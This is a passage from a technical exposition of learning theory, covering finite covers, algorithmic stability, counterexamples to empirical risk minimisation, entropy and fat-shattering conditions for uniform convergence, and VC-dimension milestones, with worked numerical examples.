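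Benedek and Itai asked more generally which classes a learner can learn when it knows the distribution of the inputs and some function in the class gives the correct labels. *Learnability with respect to fixed distributions* (1991) shows that these are the classes with a finite cover for every ε > 0, meaning a finite set of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them. The distance between two functions is the probability that they disagree on a new input. Kulkarni (1989), commenting on an earlier version, noted that this condition is the same as finite metric entropy, the logarithm of the size of the smallest cover.

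To learn from a cover, the learner applies ERM to the cover alone. If the cover has M functions and comes within ε/2 of every function in the class, its best member has a population error at most ε/2 above the best in the class. The learner fixes the M functions before seeing the data, so Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound apply. With

n ≥ (8/ε²) ln(2M/δ)

examples, the chosen function is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. This works for noisy labels too.

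Finite covers are also necessary. If there is no finite cover for some ε, the class contains arbitrarily many functions that are pairwise more than ε apart. Suppose the target is one of M such functions. A given set of n inputs can be labelled in at most 2ⁿ ways, so the learner can return at most 2ⁿ different functions. Each of these is within ε/2 of at most one target. If M is above 2ⁿ⁺¹, the learner's error is therefore at least ε/2 for more than half of the targets, and we can choose such an M for any n.

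The entropy condition implies that the class has a finite ε-cover for every ε > 0. Each pair of functions in the class has a disagreement set, the inputs on which the two functions differ. If the functions produce N patterns on a sample, the disagreement sets produce at most N². Their entropy is therefore at most 2H(n), and their entropy rate is zero if the original class's rate is. So for large n there is a sample on which every pair disagrees with a frequency within ε of its probability. Functions with the same pattern never disagree on this sample, so they disagree with probability at most ε. Choosing one function for each pattern therefore gives a finite ε-cover.

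The converse fails, and a positive entropy rate does not determine whether a class has finite covers. Under the uniform distribution, the class of all finite sets has entropy rate ln 2, yet a single function covers it at distance 0. The sine classifiers, which label x by the sign of sin(bx), also have entropy rate ln 2, but they have no finite cover, because the functions with b = 2π, 4π, 8π and so on each disagree with one another on exactly half the interval. Even a learner that knows the distribution cannot learn this class.

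Pestov studies learners that know only that the input distribution gives no single point positive probability. He modifies the VC dimension by replacing each point of a shattered set with an uncountable set of points, all of which must receive the same label. The class of finite and cofinite sets has modified dimension 1, because no set in the class can contain one uncountable set and miss another. Assuming Martin's axiom, an additional axiom of set theory, Pestov proves that a single rule can learn a class under all such distributions exactly when its modified dimension is finite.

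A learner can also avoid memorisation by penalising large sets. Structural risk minimisation, which Sterkenburg defends as a form of Occam's razor, arranges the functions in a sequence of classes of finite VC dimension and adds to the empirical error a penalty that grows with the dimension. The class of sets with at most k points has VC dimension k. Suppose all labels are 1 and n = 1,000. Memorising the whole sample lowers the empirical error from 1 to 0, but the penalty rises from about 0.06 to 1.30, assuming 95% confidence, weights that halve from each class to the next, and a leading constant of 1. The rule therefore chooses the empty set, whose empirical error of 1 equals its true error. No set in the class predicts any better, but memorisation no longer hides this behind a low empirical error.

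### Learning through stability

In binary classification, learnability, learnability by ERM and uniform convergence are equivalent if a single rule must work for all distributions at a common rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that this equivalence does not hold for more general losses.

In one construction, the learner chooses a vector h with infinitely many coordinates and length at most 1. For each example, a separate fair coin flip decides whether each coordinate counts, and the loss is the length of the part of h that counts. The best choice is the zero vector, with loss 0. A given coordinate counts in none of the n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so among infinitely many coordinates there is almost surely one that never counts. The vector of length 1 along that coordinate has empirical error 0 but population error 1/2. At a fixed sample size, finitely many coordinates are enough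 to make such a vector likely. With ten examples and 1,024 coordinates, one exists with probability above 63%.

ERM could still choose the zero vector here. To remove this possibility, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a small term to the loss,

0.01 Σ 2⁻ⁱ(hᵢ − 1)²,

which pulls every coordinate towards 1. The empirical minimiser is now unique. Without the limit on length, a coordinate that never counted would go all the way to 1, so the minimiser uses the full length of 1. On average half of its squared length counts, and a length of at most 1 is never smaller than its square, so its population error is at least 1/2. The zero vector has error 0.01. ERM therefore fails at every sample size, with no ties to blame.

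A different rule solves the problem. It minimises the empirical error plus (λ/2)|h|², where |h| is the length of h. The analysis relies on stability, meaning that the output of the rule changes little when one example changes. Suppose that the loss changes by at most G times the distance between two vectors. Replace one example, and let r be the distance between the old and new minimisers. Because of the added square, the old objective is at least λr²/2 higher at the new minimiser than at the old one. But the two objectives differ in only one example, so this increase can be at most 2Gr/n. Hence

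r ≤ 4G/(λn),

and the loss on any example changes by at most 4G²/(λn).

This also bounds the average gap between population and empirical error. After we replace the i-th example, the original i-th example is new to the rule, so its loss under the new minimiser is an honest estimate of population error. Its loss under the old minimiser is part of the empirical error. The two differ by at most 4G²/(λn). The penalty itself costs at most λ/2, so the expected population error is at most

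λ/2 + 4G²/(λn)

above the best. Choosing λ = G√(8/n) makes this 2.83 G/√n. In the example G is close to 1, so with 10,000 examples the expected error is at most about 0.04, compared with at least 0.5 for ERM. The number of coordinates does not appear in the bound.

ERM can itself be stable without uniform convergence. If the first loss, without the small extra term, includes the penalty with λ = 1/2, ERM is consistent and its expected excess error is of order 1/n. But a vector of length 2c along a coordinate that never counted in the sample has population error c + c² and empirical error c². For c = 0.1 these are 0.11 and 0.01. ERM is not nontrivially consistent, because the lowest empirical error among vectors with population error at least 0.1 stays at or below 0.01. ERM still succeeds because the empirical error of these vectors is no lower than that of the best vector.

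Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that Vapnik's definition excludes more than trivial cases. In its general form, their loss measures the distance from h to a random point, so no single vector need have the lowest loss on every example. The zero vector does in a special case, much like φ, which could prompt the objection that their example is trivial. Their result does not contradict the key theorem, which concerns only nontrivial consistency. They also prove that a problem is learnable exactly when it can be learned by a stable rule whose empirical error approaches the minimum as n grows.

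The idea of stability is older than this result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trace it to Rogers and Wagner's 1978 work on nearest-neighbour rules, which label an input using the labels of the closest examples. Uniform convergence cannot explain why these rules work, because the functions they can produce form a class of unlimited complexity.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, sharpen what stability guarantees for a single sample. Suppose that changing one example changes the loss on any input by at most γ, and that losses lie between 0 and M. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between population and empirical error is then at most a constant times

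γ ln(1/δ) + M √(ln(1/δ)/n).

Bousquet and Elisseeff published the first such bound in 2002. Apart from the dependence on δ, it had γ√n where the new bound has γ. When γ = 1/√n, the old bound does not shrink as n grows, while the new one shrinks like 1/√n. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen remove the last factor of ln n from the intermediate results and show that the new bound is the best possible up to constants.

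### Choosing among minimisers

The same paper contains a counterexample in which the choice among empirical minimisers decides the outcome. For a sample of size n, let each example be a number j drawn uniformly from 1 to 2n. The learner chooses u between 0 and 1 and numbers v₁, …, v₂ₙ between −1 and 1, with loss

1 − u + (1 − vⱼ)²/4.

Setting u and all the vⱼ to 1 gives population error 0. ERM may instead set vⱼ = 1 for the numbers in the sample and vⱼ = −1 for all others. This gives empirical error 0, but the loss is 1 on every number outside the sample. At least half of the 2n numbers are outside it, so the population error is at least 1/2, and about 0.61 on average.

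Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen use this to disprove a 2025 theorem by Zhu and colleagues, which bounded the error of every empirical minimiser by a quantity that tends to 0 regardless of the number of parameters. The losses in their counterexample are smooth and meet the theorem's other conditions with the same constants for every n, but the conclusion fails.

The counterexample does not show that ERM is inconsistent for a fixed class, because its number of possible values grows with the sample size. If that number stays fixed, a large sample eventually contains every value, and every empirical minimiser does well. The entropy behaves in the same way for a simpler class with 0-1 loss, all subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2n. A sample of n contains about 0.79n different numbers, so H(n)/n is about 0.55, close to its maximum. If the range of numbers stays fixed as n grows, H(n)/n tends to 0.

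### Does the analysis of ERM have to be worst-case?

Vapnik concludes from the key theorem that any analysis of ERM must be a "worst case analysis". He adds in a footnote that around 1990 several researchers hoped for a theory of "real-case analysis", and that the theorem makes such a theory impossible for ERM. The worst case here is the function in the class whose empirical error is furthest below its population error, not the worst distribution, since the theorem holds for each P separately.

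The conclusion depends heavily on the definition of nontrivial consistency. That definition requires the lowest empirical error to be right at every level of population error, and the proof with bands shows that any function with a misleadingly low empirical error violates this requirement at some level. If we ask only that ERM find a function close to the best, the function whose empirical error falls furthest below its population error need not matter. In the example where the loss includes the penalty, this largest gap stays at 1/2 or more, while the excess error of ERM tends to 0.

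Vapnik's case is stronger when the learner must choose a class before knowing anything about the labels. A class with a positive entropy rate may suit some labellings, but ERM over it fails if the labels are coin flips, and the low training error does not reveal the failure.

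## Losses that take real values

With 0-1 loss, the pattern count N is finite because there are at most 2ⁿ possible loss vectors on n examples. With absolute or squared error, N can be infinite even for a single example. Suppose the labels lie between 0 and 1, the learner predicts the same number t for every input, and the loss is |y − t|. On one example with y = 0.3, the loss takes every value from 0 to 0.7 as t varies from 0 to 1, so N and ln N are infinite.

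This class is nevertheless easy to learn. Every t is within 0.05 of one of the eleven predictions 0, 0.1, …, 1, and moving t by 0.05 changes every loss by at most 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, a large sample probably gives a small gap between empirical and population error for all eleven. Any other t has empirical and population errors within 0.05 of those of the nearest of the eleven, so its gap is at most 0.1 larger.

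### Nets on the sample

The general theory also counts loss vectors only up to a tolerance. Take losses between 0 and 1, so that the loss vector of each function on the sample is a point in an n-dimensional cube. An ε-net on the sample is a finite set of these loss vectors such that every function's loss vector is within ε of some member of the net in every coordinate. Write N(ε) for the size of the smallest ε-net on the sample, and let

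H(ε, n) = E ln N(ε).

H(ε, n) is always finite. We can cut the cube into ⌈1/ε⌉ⁿ smaller cubes with sides of at most ε and keep one loss vector from each small cube that contains any, so H(ε, n) is at most n ln⌈1/ε⌉.

Vapnik and Červonenkis (1981), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the uniform convergence of empirical means*, proved that for bounded losses, two-sided uniform convergence holds exactly when

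H(ε, n)/n → 0 for every ε > 0.

For 0-1 loss, two different loss vectors differ by 1 in some coordinate, so for ε < 1 a net must contain every pattern. N(ε) therefore equals the number of patterns N, and H(ε, n) = H(n).

To see why the condition is sufficient, we can reuse the proof with random signs. Replacing a loss vector by the nearest member of the net changes its signed average by at most ε, and Massart's lemma covers the N(ε) members. After subtracting 1/2 from every loss, as before, this gives

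E D ≤ 2ε + √(2(H(ε, n) + ln 2)/n).

If H(ε, n)/n tends to 0 for only one ε, the bound only brings E D down to 2ε, so the theorem requires this convergence for every ε. One example is the class of losses that equal 0.1 on a finite subset of the interval and 0 elsewhere, under the uniform distribution. The entropy is 0 for ε ≥ 0.1, because one vector is a net, but n ln 2 for smaller ε. D is 0.1 at every sample size.

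When the condition fails, Vapnik calls the class potentially non-falsifiable. There are then two functions of an example, ψ₀ and ψ₁, whose expected values differ by some w > 0. On almost every sample, however we choose between ψ₀ and ψ₁ at each example, some function in the class has losses as close as we like to the chosen values. This rules out uniform convergence. If we draw 2n examples, some function has losses close to ψ₁ on the first n and close to ψ₀ on the rest. Its average losses on the two halves differ by about w, so D is about w/2 or more on at least one half. In the 0-1 case, ψ₁ is 1 and ψ₀ is 0 on the region where every labelling fits, and they agree elsewhere.

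Dudley, Giné and Zinn (1991), in *Uniform and Universal Glivenko-Cantelli Classes*, quote Talagrand's theorem on witnesses for real-valued functions, with two constants α < β replacing the labels 0 and 1. For every n and almost any 2n points in the witness, some function in the class is below α at the first n points and above β at the other n.

### Covering the whole class instead

The classical metric entropy, which measures the size of the covers in the previous section, involves no sample. It is too strict here if it requires closeness at every possible input. Any two distinct thresholds differ by 1 at some input, so the class of thresholds has no finite net for ε < 1, although it needs at most n + 1 vectors on a sample of n points. A finite net of this kind is still sufficient, because it also works on every sample. Functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] with slope at most 1 have one. A bound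 in *2.3. Entropy Inequalities* (2021), notes that follow Sara van de Geer's textbook, gives them a metric entropy of at most 42 at ε = 0.1, whatever the sample size.

The covers in the previous section had to be close only on average under P. That is too weak a requirement here, because a single function covers all the finite sets, yet D does not tend to 0 for them.

Brackets avoid this problem. A bracket is a pair of functions l ≤ u with E(u − l) ≤ ε, and it contains every function between them. If, for every ε > 0, finitely many brackets cover the whole class, then D tends to 0. This is because the gap of any function is at most ε more than the largest gap among the finitely many functions l and u, to which the ordinary law of large numbers applies (Banerjee 2010, *Empirical Processes*). When ε < 1, no finite number of brackets covers all the finite sets.

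### Non-decreasing functions at two scales

Consider the non-decreasing functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1], and let the loss be the function's own value. Sort the sample points and round each value down to a multiple of ε. The rounded values are still non-decreasing, so the net consists of functions in the class, and each sequence of values rises through at most k = ⌊1/ε⌋ steps. There are C(n + k, k) such sequences, which gives

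H(ε, n) ≤ ln C(n + k, k).

For fixed ε this grows like k ln n, so the condition holds for every P.

| n | H(ε, n)/n at most, ε = 0.1 | H(ε, n)/n at most, ε = 0.01 | Bound on E D, ε = 0.1 | Bound on E D, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.054 | 0.332 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.0077 | 0.056 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00012 | 0.0010 | 0.22 | 0.065 |

The coarser net gives the better bound at 10,000 examples, but its bound cannot fall below 0.2. At a million examples, the finer net gives a much better bound.

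Both bounds are very loose here. A non-decreasing function g is an average of step functions, because g(x) is the proportion of levels t between 0 and 1 that lie below g(x). Its gap is therefore at most the largest gap in Glivenko's theorem, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality puts E D below 0.013 at 10,000 examples.

If the functions are predictions rather than losses, we need a net for their losses. With labels and predictions in [0, 1], changing a prediction by at most ε/2 changes the squared error by at most ε. An ε/2-net for the predictions therefore gives an ε-net for the losses, so if the entropy condition holds for the predictions, it also holds for the losses.

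### Unbounded losses

Squared error is unbounded if the labels are. Log loss, which is −ln p when the model gave the outcome probability p, grows without limit as p approaches 0. For such losses, sublinear entropy alone does not guarantee that empirical risk minimisation is consistent.

Suppose each example is a positive whole number, and the number k has probability pₖ > 0. For each k, the class contains a function whose loss is 1/pₖ on k and 0 on every other number. All these functions have population error 1. A sample of n examples contains at most n different numbers, so the class produces at most n + 1 loss vectors, and H(ε, n) ≤ ln(n + 1) for every ε. But infinitely many numbers are missing from any sample, and the functions for those numbers have empirical error 0. D is therefore at least 1 at every sample size, and ERM picks a function with empirical error 0 and population error 1.

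The missing condition concerns the envelope G, the largest absolute loss that any function in the class has on a given example. Here G is 1/pₖ on the number k, so its expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Banerjee states the theorem for unbounded losses, in which truncation at M means setting all losses to 0 on examples where G exceeds M. If the expected absolute losses have a common bound, D tends to 0 almost surely exactly when

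- G has a finite expected value;
- for every M and every ε, the entropy of the truncated losses grows sublinearly.

The entropy in this version measures the distance between loss vectors by the root mean square of their differences instead of the largest difference. Write H_M(ε, n) for it. The proof with random signs then gives

E D ≤ 2 E[G · 1(G > M)] + 2ε + 2M √(2(H_M(ε, n) + ln 2)/n),

where 1(G > M) is 1 if G exceeds M and 0 otherwise. We choose M large enough to make the first term small, then choose ε, and then let n grow. If G has infinite expected value, the first term is infinite for every M, so the argument cannot start. *Towards Empirical Process Theory for Vector-Valued Functions* (2022) uses the same truncation for functions whose values are vectors.

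For squared error with predictions between −B and B, the envelope is at most (|y| + B)², so it has a finite expected value if the labels have finite variance. A weaker condition is enough for ERM, because subtracting the same quantity from every function's loss does not change which function has the lowest average loss. Subtracting y² from (y − f(x))² leaves f(x)² − 2y f(x), which is at most B² + 2B|y| in absolute value, so the new envelope has a finite expected value if |y| does. For absolute error with constant predictions from a bounded interval, Banerjee subtracts the loss of one fixed prediction, and the differences are bounded no matter how heavy the labels' tails are.

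For log loss, Vapnik's bounds on the densities exclude normal densities on the whole line, but the envelope condition can include them. If each density has variance 1 and a mean between −5 and 5, the loss at x is at most 0.92 + (|x| + 5)²/2, which has a finite expected value whenever x has finite variance.

ERM can also work when D is infinite. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and the model gives label 1 any probability q strictly between 0 and 1. If 51% of the labels in the sample are 1, the gap at q is 0.01 |ln((1 − q)/q)|, which has no upper limit. ERM still picks q = 0.51, close to the best value of 0.5. It is nontrivially consistent, even though empirical error falls arbitrarily far below population error as q approaches 1. The key theorem does not apply because the population errors have no upper bound.

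Consistency requires only convergence in probability, and this does not require a finite expected envelope either. Dudley and colleagues give an example in which each data point is a vector along one of infinitely many perpendicular axes. Axis i has probability proportional to 1/i², and the vector on it has length i/(1 + ln i) and a random sign. The functions are the inner products with all vectors of length at most 1, so D is the length of the sample average, which tends to 0 in probability. The envelope at a data point is the point's length, which has infinite expectation. As the sample grows, the n-th point is therefore longer than n for infinitely many n with probability 1, which prevents D from converging to 0 almost surely.

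### Fat-shattering and all distributions at once

So far P has been fixed. If D must tend to 0 for every P, integrable envelopes no longer help. Dudley and colleagues prove that a single constant must then bound the difference between the largest and smallest values of every function in the class. Otherwise, some distribution would put small probabilities on points where the functions differ enormously, and these rare points would dominate the averages.

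For bounded functions, Alon, Ben-David and colleagues (1997), in *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability*, found a combinatorial condition for convergence at a rate common to all distributions. It uses a version of shattering with a margin γ, which Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire had introduced. A class γ-shatters the points x₁, …, x_d if there are levels r₁, …, r_d such that, however we mark the points high or low, some function in the class is

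- at least rᵢ + γ at every high point;
- at most rᵢ − γ at every low point.

The fat-shattering dimension at γ is the size of the largest γ-shattered set. For 0/1 functions and γ up to 1/2, it equals the VC dimension.

The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ of the non-decreasing functions with values in [0, 1] is ⌊1/(2γ)⌋. A non-decreasing function can be γ above its level at one point and γ below its level at a later point only if the later level is at least 2γ higher. The levels γ, 3γ, 5γ and so on achieve this. The dimension is therefore 10 at γ = 0.05 and 100 at γ = 0.005. Without a margin, the class shatters arbitrarily large sets, so we would wrongly conclude from a dimension that ignores scale that convergence fails.

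The theorem of Alon and colleagues applies separately at each scale γ. If the dimension at γ is finite, then D is at most 24γ with high probability once n is large enough, and the n required does not depend on P. If the dimension is infinite, no such guarantee is possible for any error below γ. Hence D tends to 0 uniformly over all distributions exactly when the dimension is finite for every γ > 0.

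A short argument for the negative half gives an even larger error, 2γ. For a large sample size n, choose a γ-shattered set with far more than n points and let P be uniform on it. Some function in the class is at least γ below the shattering levels at every sample point and at least γ above them at every other point. The levels don't depend on the sample, so their average on the sample is close to their average on the whole set. So the function's average on the sample is lower than its expected value by about 2γ or more.

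For the positive half, Alon and colleagues round the function values and extend the combinatorial lemma to functions with several possible values. If d is the dimension at ε/4, every sample of n points has an ε-net with at most

2 (4n/ε²)^(d log₂(2en/(dε)))

members. The logarithm of this number grows like (ln n)². So if we take the largest entropy over all samples instead of the average under P, either it grows no faster than (ln n)² for every ε, or it grows linearly for some ε. Intermediate rates such as √n, which occurred for subsets of the whole numbers under a fixed P, are impossible.

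Alon and colleagues conjectured that (ln n)² could be replaced by ln n for classes that converge uniformly over all distributions. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*. They also showed that a class whose dimension is finite only above some positive scale may need almost (ln n)² at some tolerances.

Their other main result determines what error a given scale allows. If s = 2γ is the distance between the high and low values, the 1997 theorem guarantees an error of 12s, which Peter Bartlett and Philip Long later reduced to about 2s. Aiyer and colleagues proved that errors arbitrarily close to s are achievable for all distributions exactly when the dimension is finite at every separation greater than s, so the short argument above gives the correct limit.

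The number of examples took longer to settle. Colomboni, Esposito and Paudice (2023), in *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension*, removed the extra logarithmic factors from the sample size, but at a larger multiple of the scale. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, combined the two improvements. If d is the dimension at separation s, an error of s + ε with probability at least 1 − δ takes a number of examples of order

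(d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

Some classes need this many, so the dimension at that one scale cannot give a better general bound. For a class whose dimension is finite at every scale, such as the non-decreasing functions, the learner can reduce s as well as ε.

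## Speed of convergence and guarantees for every distribution

The VC entropy condition concerns a limit under one distribution P. It does not determine how large a sample must be for the gap D to become small, or whether one sample size is enough for every P. Vapnik addressed both questions using two larger measures of the pattern count.

### Three logarithms and three milestones

The annealed entropy is the logarithm of the expected pattern count, ln E N, whereas H(n) is the expected logarithm. The growth function G(n) is the logarithm of the largest pattern count on any n points, so it does not depend on P. The three are ordered:

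H(n) = E ln N ≤ ln E N ≤ G(n).

The first inequality is Jensen's, since the logarithm is concave. The second holds because an average cannot exceed the largest value.

For thresholds under a continuous distribution, N is always n + 1, so the entropy H(n), the annealed entropy and the growth function G(n) all equal ln(n + 1). They can differ widely for the class of all subsets of the positive whole numbers. When the probability pₖ of drawing k is proportional to 1/k² and n = 10,000, H(n) is 96, the annealed entropy is about 111 and G(n) is 6,931.

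Vapnik built three "milestones" of learning theory on them:

- If H(n)/n → 0, ERM is consistent under P.
- If (ln E N)/n → 0, ERM also converges fast under P.
- G(n)/n → 0 is necessary and sufficient for ERM to be consistent whatever P is, and it also makes convergence fast.

Fast convergence here means that for some constant b > 0 and all n above some n₀,

P(R(fₙ) − inf R > ε) < exp(−bε²n).

The second milestone follows from the 1971 bound, 4 E N₂ₙ exp(−ε²n/8). If the annealed entropy is sublinear, ln E N₂ₙ is below ε²n/16 for large enough n, so the bound is below 4 exp(−ε²n/16). Vapnik left open whether fast convergence requires this condition.

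### Why the first two milestones coincide

The annealed entropy might seem able to grow much faster than H(n). If a class shattered one sample in a million and produced a single pattern on all the others, H(n) would be a millionth of n ln 2, but the annealed entropy would be close to n ln 2 for large n. Boucheron and colleagues proved that this cannot happen when the examples are independent. Their inequality, from a 1999 preprint published in 2000, is

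ln E N ≤ H(n)/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 H(n).

The proof uses Z = log₂ N, the random entropy in bits. Let Zᵢ be its value when we leave out the i-th example. One more example at most doubles the number of patterns, so Z − Zᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Han's inequality, which also showed that H(n)/n never rises, gives

Σ (Z − Zᵢ) ≤ Z.

For s > 0, let Λ(s) = ln E e^(sZ). A general inequality for functions of independent examples states that

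E[sZ e^(sZ)] − Λ(s) E e^(sZ) ≤ Σ E[e^(sZ) ψ(Z − Zᵢ)], where ψ(u) = e^(−su) + su − 1.

The left side measures how much e^(sZ) varies, and the right side adds up the variation due to each example. Since ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, ψ(u) is at most u ψ(1) for u between 0 and 1. The right side is therefore at most (e^(−s) + s − 1) E[Z e^(sZ)]. Dividing by E e^(sZ) turns E[Z e^(sZ)] into the derivative Λ′(s), and rearranging gives

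(1 − e^(−s)) Λ′(s) ≤ Λ(s).

It follows that Λ(s)/(eˢ − 1) never increases with s. As s approaches 0, this ratio tends to E Z, so

Λ(s) ≤ (eˢ − 1) E Z.

Setting s = ln 2 gives e^(sZ) = N and eˢ − 1 = 1, so the inequality becomes ln E N ≤ E Z = H(n)/ln 2.

The bound on Λ(s) is an equality when Z is a Poisson variable, which leads to a distribution and class that attain the constant. Let each example be 0 with probability 1 − μ/n and each of the numbers from 1 to n² with probability μ/n³. Let the class contain all sets of positive whole numbers, so 0 always gets label 0. For large n, the number K of different positive numbers in the sample is approximately Poisson with mean μ, and N = 2ᴷ. Then H(n) is close to μ ln 2, while E 2ᴷ is close to e^μ, so the annealed entropy is close to μ. With μ = 10, a sample with ten different positive numbers has 1,024 patterns, but the average of N is about 22,000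 because a few samples have far more patterns.

In this example P changes with n, but a fixed P can also come close to the constant. If each example is 0 with probability 99% and otherwise uniform on the interval, and the class contains the finite sets that exclude 0, the ratio is ln(1.01)/(0.01 ln 2), or about 1.436, at every n.

The same bound on Λ(s) shows how closely the random entropy concentrates around its mean. Boucheron and colleagues derive

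P(Z ≥ E Z + t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2 E Z + 2t/3)),

and a similar bound for values below the mean. For the whole numbers with pₖ proportional to 1/k², 10,000 draws contain 138 different numbers on average, and the bounds put the actual number between 88 and 188 with probability above 99.9%.

H(n) and the annealed entropy are therefore both sublinear or both linear. Boucheron and colleagues conclude that ERM is nontrivially consistent and converges fast exactly when the annealed entropy rate is zero. This is correct for two-sided uniform convergence, but ERM can be consistent without such convergence, as it is over the finite sets when all labels are 0.

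### Exponential bounds and arbitrarily slow learning

Vapnik motivated the second milestone by remarking that ERM can be consistent and still converge arbitrarily slowly. This seems contradictory if the first milestone already implies fast convergence, but the two claims can be reconciled by considering what n₀ may depend on.

McDiarmid's inequality, also called the bounded-differences inequality, limits how far D rises above its average without any mention of entropy:

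P(D ≥ E D + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

To prove it, we reveal the examples one at a time and track the expected value of D given the examples seen so far. Changing one example changes D by at most 1/n, so at each step the new expected value lies in an interval of width at most 1/n. By Hoeffding's lemma, each step contributes a factor of at most exp(s²/(8n²)) to E exp(s(D − E D)), so after n steps this expectation is at most exp(s²/(8n)). Markov's inequality then bounds the probability by exp(s²/(8n) − st), which is exp(−2nt²) for s = 4nt.

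If D tends to 0 in probability, E D tends to 0 too, because D never exceeds 1. The excess error of ERM is at most 2D, so once E D is below ε/4,

P(R(fₙ) − inf R > ε) ≤ P(D > ε/2) ≤ exp(−nε²/8).

This is fast convergence in Vapnik's sense, with an n₀ that depends on ε. It holds for every class and distribution P that satisfy the entropy condition. With 10,000 examples, D exceeds its average by more than 0.013 at most 5% of the time, however rich the class, but the average can fall very slowly as the number of examples grows.

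If the hypothesis class is all subsets of the positive integers and the correct label is always 1, ERM may return the set of numbers in the sample, which mislabels every other number. Its expected population error is then the probability that the next number drawn is new. If the probability pₖ of drawing k is proportional to 1/k², this error is about 0.69/√n, or 0.007 at 10,000 examples. If pₖ is proportional to 1/k^1.1, the error falls only like n^(−1/11), so halving it takes 2,048 times as many examples.

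| Examples | Expected error, pₖ proportional to 1/k² | Expected error, pₖ proportional to 1/k^1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One million | 0.0007 | 0.32 |
| One billion | 0.00002 | 0.17 |
| One trillion | 0.0000007 | 0.09 |

In the last column, the expected error first drops below 0.1 at about 340 billion examples. For ε = 0.1, the exponential bound cannot take effect much earlier.

No rate of convergence, however slow, holds for every distribution. Given any sequence r(n) that tends to 0, choose sample sizes n₁ < n₂ < … such that r(n) is at most 2^(−j−3) for all n ≥ nⱼ. Divide the whole numbers into consecutive blocks, with at least nⱼ numbers in block j, and let P spread probability 2^(−j) evenly over block j. Each number in block j + 1 then has probability at most 1/nⱼ₊₁, so a sample of n examples, with 2 ≤ n ≤ nⱼ₊₁, misses any given number in that block with probability at least 1/4. Since the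 block has probability 2^(−j−1), the expected error is at least 2^(−j−3), which is at least r(n) when n is between nⱼ and nⱼ₊₁. The entropy condition still holds, as it does for every P on the whole numbers.

If instead a single n₀ had to work for every ε, integrating the exponential bound over ε would limit the expected excess error to ½√(π/(bn)). The distribution with pₖ proportional to 1/k^1.1 violates this limit, although its annealed entropy is sublinear. So the second milestone guarantees fast convergence only if n₀ may depend on ε, and then it adds nothing to the first milestone. A useful bound on the speed must use the actual size of H(n)/n, as the random-signs bound does.

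### The growth function is linear or logarithmic

To get a bound that holds for every P, we can replace H(n) with G(n), which can grow in only two ways. If the class shatters sets of every finite size, G(n) = n ln 2 for all n, and the VC dimension is infinite. Otherwise there is a largest shattered set, and its size d is the VC dimension. Every subset of a shattered set is shattered, so G(n) = n ln 2 up to n = d. Beyond that, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits N to the number of subsets with at most d points. Younes bounds this number, for d ≥ 1, with

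C(n, k) ≤ nᵏ/k! ≤ (n/d)ᵈ dᵏ/k!, for k ≤ d ≤ n.

The terms dᵏ/k! add up to at most eᵈ, which gives

G(n) ≤ d(1 + ln(n/d)).

So once G(n) falls below n ln 2 at a single sample size, it grows at most logarithmically.

Linear classifiers on inputs with m coordinates have VC dimension m + 1, and Younes gives a short proof. He attaches an extra coordinate 1 to each input, so a classifier labels an extended input v by the sign of an inner product β·v. If m + 1 extended inputs are linearly independent, we can choose β to give the products any values, so the class shatters these inputs. Among m + 2 extended inputs, one must be a linear combination of the others, say v = Σ αⱼvⱼ. If each β·vⱼ has the same sign as αⱼ, then β·v is positive, so no classifier can give the vⱼ those labels and also label v negative.

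Half-planes have m = 2 and VC dimension 3. At n = 1,000, the general bound on G(n) is 20.4, and the true value is 13.8.

### Each distribution separately or all together

By this dichotomy, the third milestone requires the VC dimension to be finite. Vapnik describes this condition as necessary and sufficient for ERM to be consistent for any probability measure, but the class of all subsets of the whole numbers seems to show that it is not necessary. The VC dimension of this class is infinite, but H(n)/n tends to 0 for every P, so D tends to 0 and ERM is consistent for every P.

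The milestone is correct if it requires one sample size to work for all distributions. Probabilists distinguish two properties:

- A class is a *universal Glivenko–Cantelli class* if D tends to 0 for each P, at a speed that may depend on P.
- It is a *uniform Glivenko–Cantelli class* if for every ε and δ, one sample size keeps the probability of D > ε below δ for all P.

Finite VC dimension is sufficient for the uniform property because the random-signs bound holds for every P when G(n) replaces H(n). For example, with VC dimension 3 and 10,000 examples, E D is at most 0.15. Finite VC dimension is also necessary, by the same argument as for fat-shattering. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for every n there is a shattered set of 100n points. When P is uniform on that set, some function is right on the whole sample and wrong on all the other points, so D is at least 0.99.

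Learners other than empirical risk minimisation also fail. If we choose the correct label of each of the 100n points by a fair coin flip, any rule mislabels half of the unseen points on average. So for some labelling its expected error is at least 0.495, although the class contains a perfect function. For the whole numbers, P must change as n grows for this to happen, because any fixed P puts most of its probability on finitely many numbers, and a large enough sample contains nearly all of them.

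| Class | VC dimension | Distributions for which D tends to 0 | One sample size for all P? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | All | Yes |
| Half-planes | 3 | All | Yes |
| All subsets of the whole numbers | Infinite | All | No |
| Convex sets in the plane | Infinite | Some, including all with a density | No |
| Finite subsets of the interval | Infinite | Those concentrated on countably many points | No |

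The uniform property also has a strong form, which requires D to stay below ε at all later sample sizes as well. For 0-1 loss and measurable D, the two forms are equivalent by the bounded-differences inequality, because the sum of its exponential bounds over all sample sizes from n onwards tends to 0 as n grows. *Equivalence of Weak and Strong Uniform Glivenko-Cantelli Classes* (Crowe, 2023) proves the equivalence for real-valued functions without the usual measurability conditions.

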